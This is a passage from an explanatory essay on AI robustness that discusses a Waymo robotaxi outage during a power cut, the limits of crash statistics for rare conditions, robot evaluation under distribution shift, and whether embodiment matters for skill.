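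This can happen quickly. In a made-up example, ten people each answer two requests a minute, so they can handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 30, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. Each car might be behaving just as it does on a normal day, when stopping to ask is a sensible precaution.

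The cars detected that something was unusual and asked for help, which in Ryle's terms shows some readiness for a case that the routine did not fit. MYCIN could not do this when a patient had cholera. The routine for handling the cars' requests failed. Waymo had designed it for a smaller fleet, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School adds that clearing a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

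Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively, and would revise its emergency procedures. These changes address the power cut that had just happened. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake might damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, so crossing junctions more decisively would not be enough, and could even be dangerous.

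### Incidents, rates and rare conditions

The power cut is weak evidence of how safely the cars drive in general. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. The data end before the power cut, and would have missed its main effect anyway, because crash rates don't include taxis that block a road without hitting anything, even if they delay an ambulance.

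A list of incidents is misleading without a denominator because large fleets have more incidents. A company with 50 crashes in 100 million miles has a tenth of the crash rate of one with five crashes in a million miles, but will be in the news more often. The 7,000 junctions are a denominator, but Waymo did not publish how many crossings led to a long delay, so nobody outside the company can calculate the failure rate. There is also no comparable figure for human drivers that day, many of whom were stuck in the same traffic.

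An overall rate can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 is driven during a power cut, and that cars crash 100 times as often on those miles. The overall crash rate would rise by only about 1 per cent. To judge how a system copes with distribution shift, evaluators need the rate for the unusual condition, which may take years to measure because the condition is rare.

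In the laboratory, Fei and colleagues could move a camera thousands of times and leave everything else unchanged, but they could only test changes they had thought of, on one robot at a time. The power cut revealed a failure that would not have appeared in a test of one car at one unlit junction, because hundreds of cars had to share a limited number of human helpers. Home robots could have a similar problem. 1X, a robot maker, plans to have remote experts supervise its NEO robot during unfamiliar tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. If a software update confused every NEO at once, many owners would be waiting for the same experts.

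### Does having a body make a difference?

Dreyfus thought that skill depended on having a body. Robotics researchers use a less demanding notion of embodiment. For instance, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes what an agent can observe and which actions it can take. Experiments can measure the effect of a body in this sense, but not the effect of a living body with needs, which mattered to Dreyfus.

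Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera, which moves with the robot's hand. The camera raised the success rate from 51.4 to 76.7 per cent on blurred or noisy images, and from 68.2 to 85.8 per cent under changed lighting. The advantage was even larger when the room camera was moved, but this is less impressive because the wrist camera stayed in its usual place on the wrist. When the arm started from an unusual position, the version with a wrist camera did slightly worse, at 37.2 per cent compared with 43.7.

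π0.7 provides evidence that a skill need not be tied to one body. Ai and colleagues had it fold shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which they had collected no folding data. These arms were longer and heavier than those it had learned to fold with. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time and gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the new arms, whereas the people who had demonstrated folding on the smaller robot often tilted the gripper. Ten experienced operators who controlled the same arms remotely, also folding shirts with them for the first time, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. The comparison is fair to the model but flatters it as a folder of shirts, because people fold much better with their own hands.

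This result counts against the idea that each skill is specific to the body that learned it. But π0.7 learned from many robots and from videos of people, so the result does not show that a system could learn to fold without data from any body. The Helix trial does not settle this either, because Figure compared initial training on videos of human activity with no initial training. The benefit might have come from the amount of video rather than the human movements in it.

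The evidence suggests that AI systems don't generally need a body for non-physical tasks. Claude and GPT-6 Astra have no bodies, and they have proved theorems and solved research problems in physics. Physical practice might still improve a model's grasp of physical facts, such as whether a cube balances more easily on a sphere or a sphere on a cube. To test this, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on a robot's own attempts to stack objects and the other on the same amount of video of other robots stacking them. They could then ask both models about shapes that neither had encountered.
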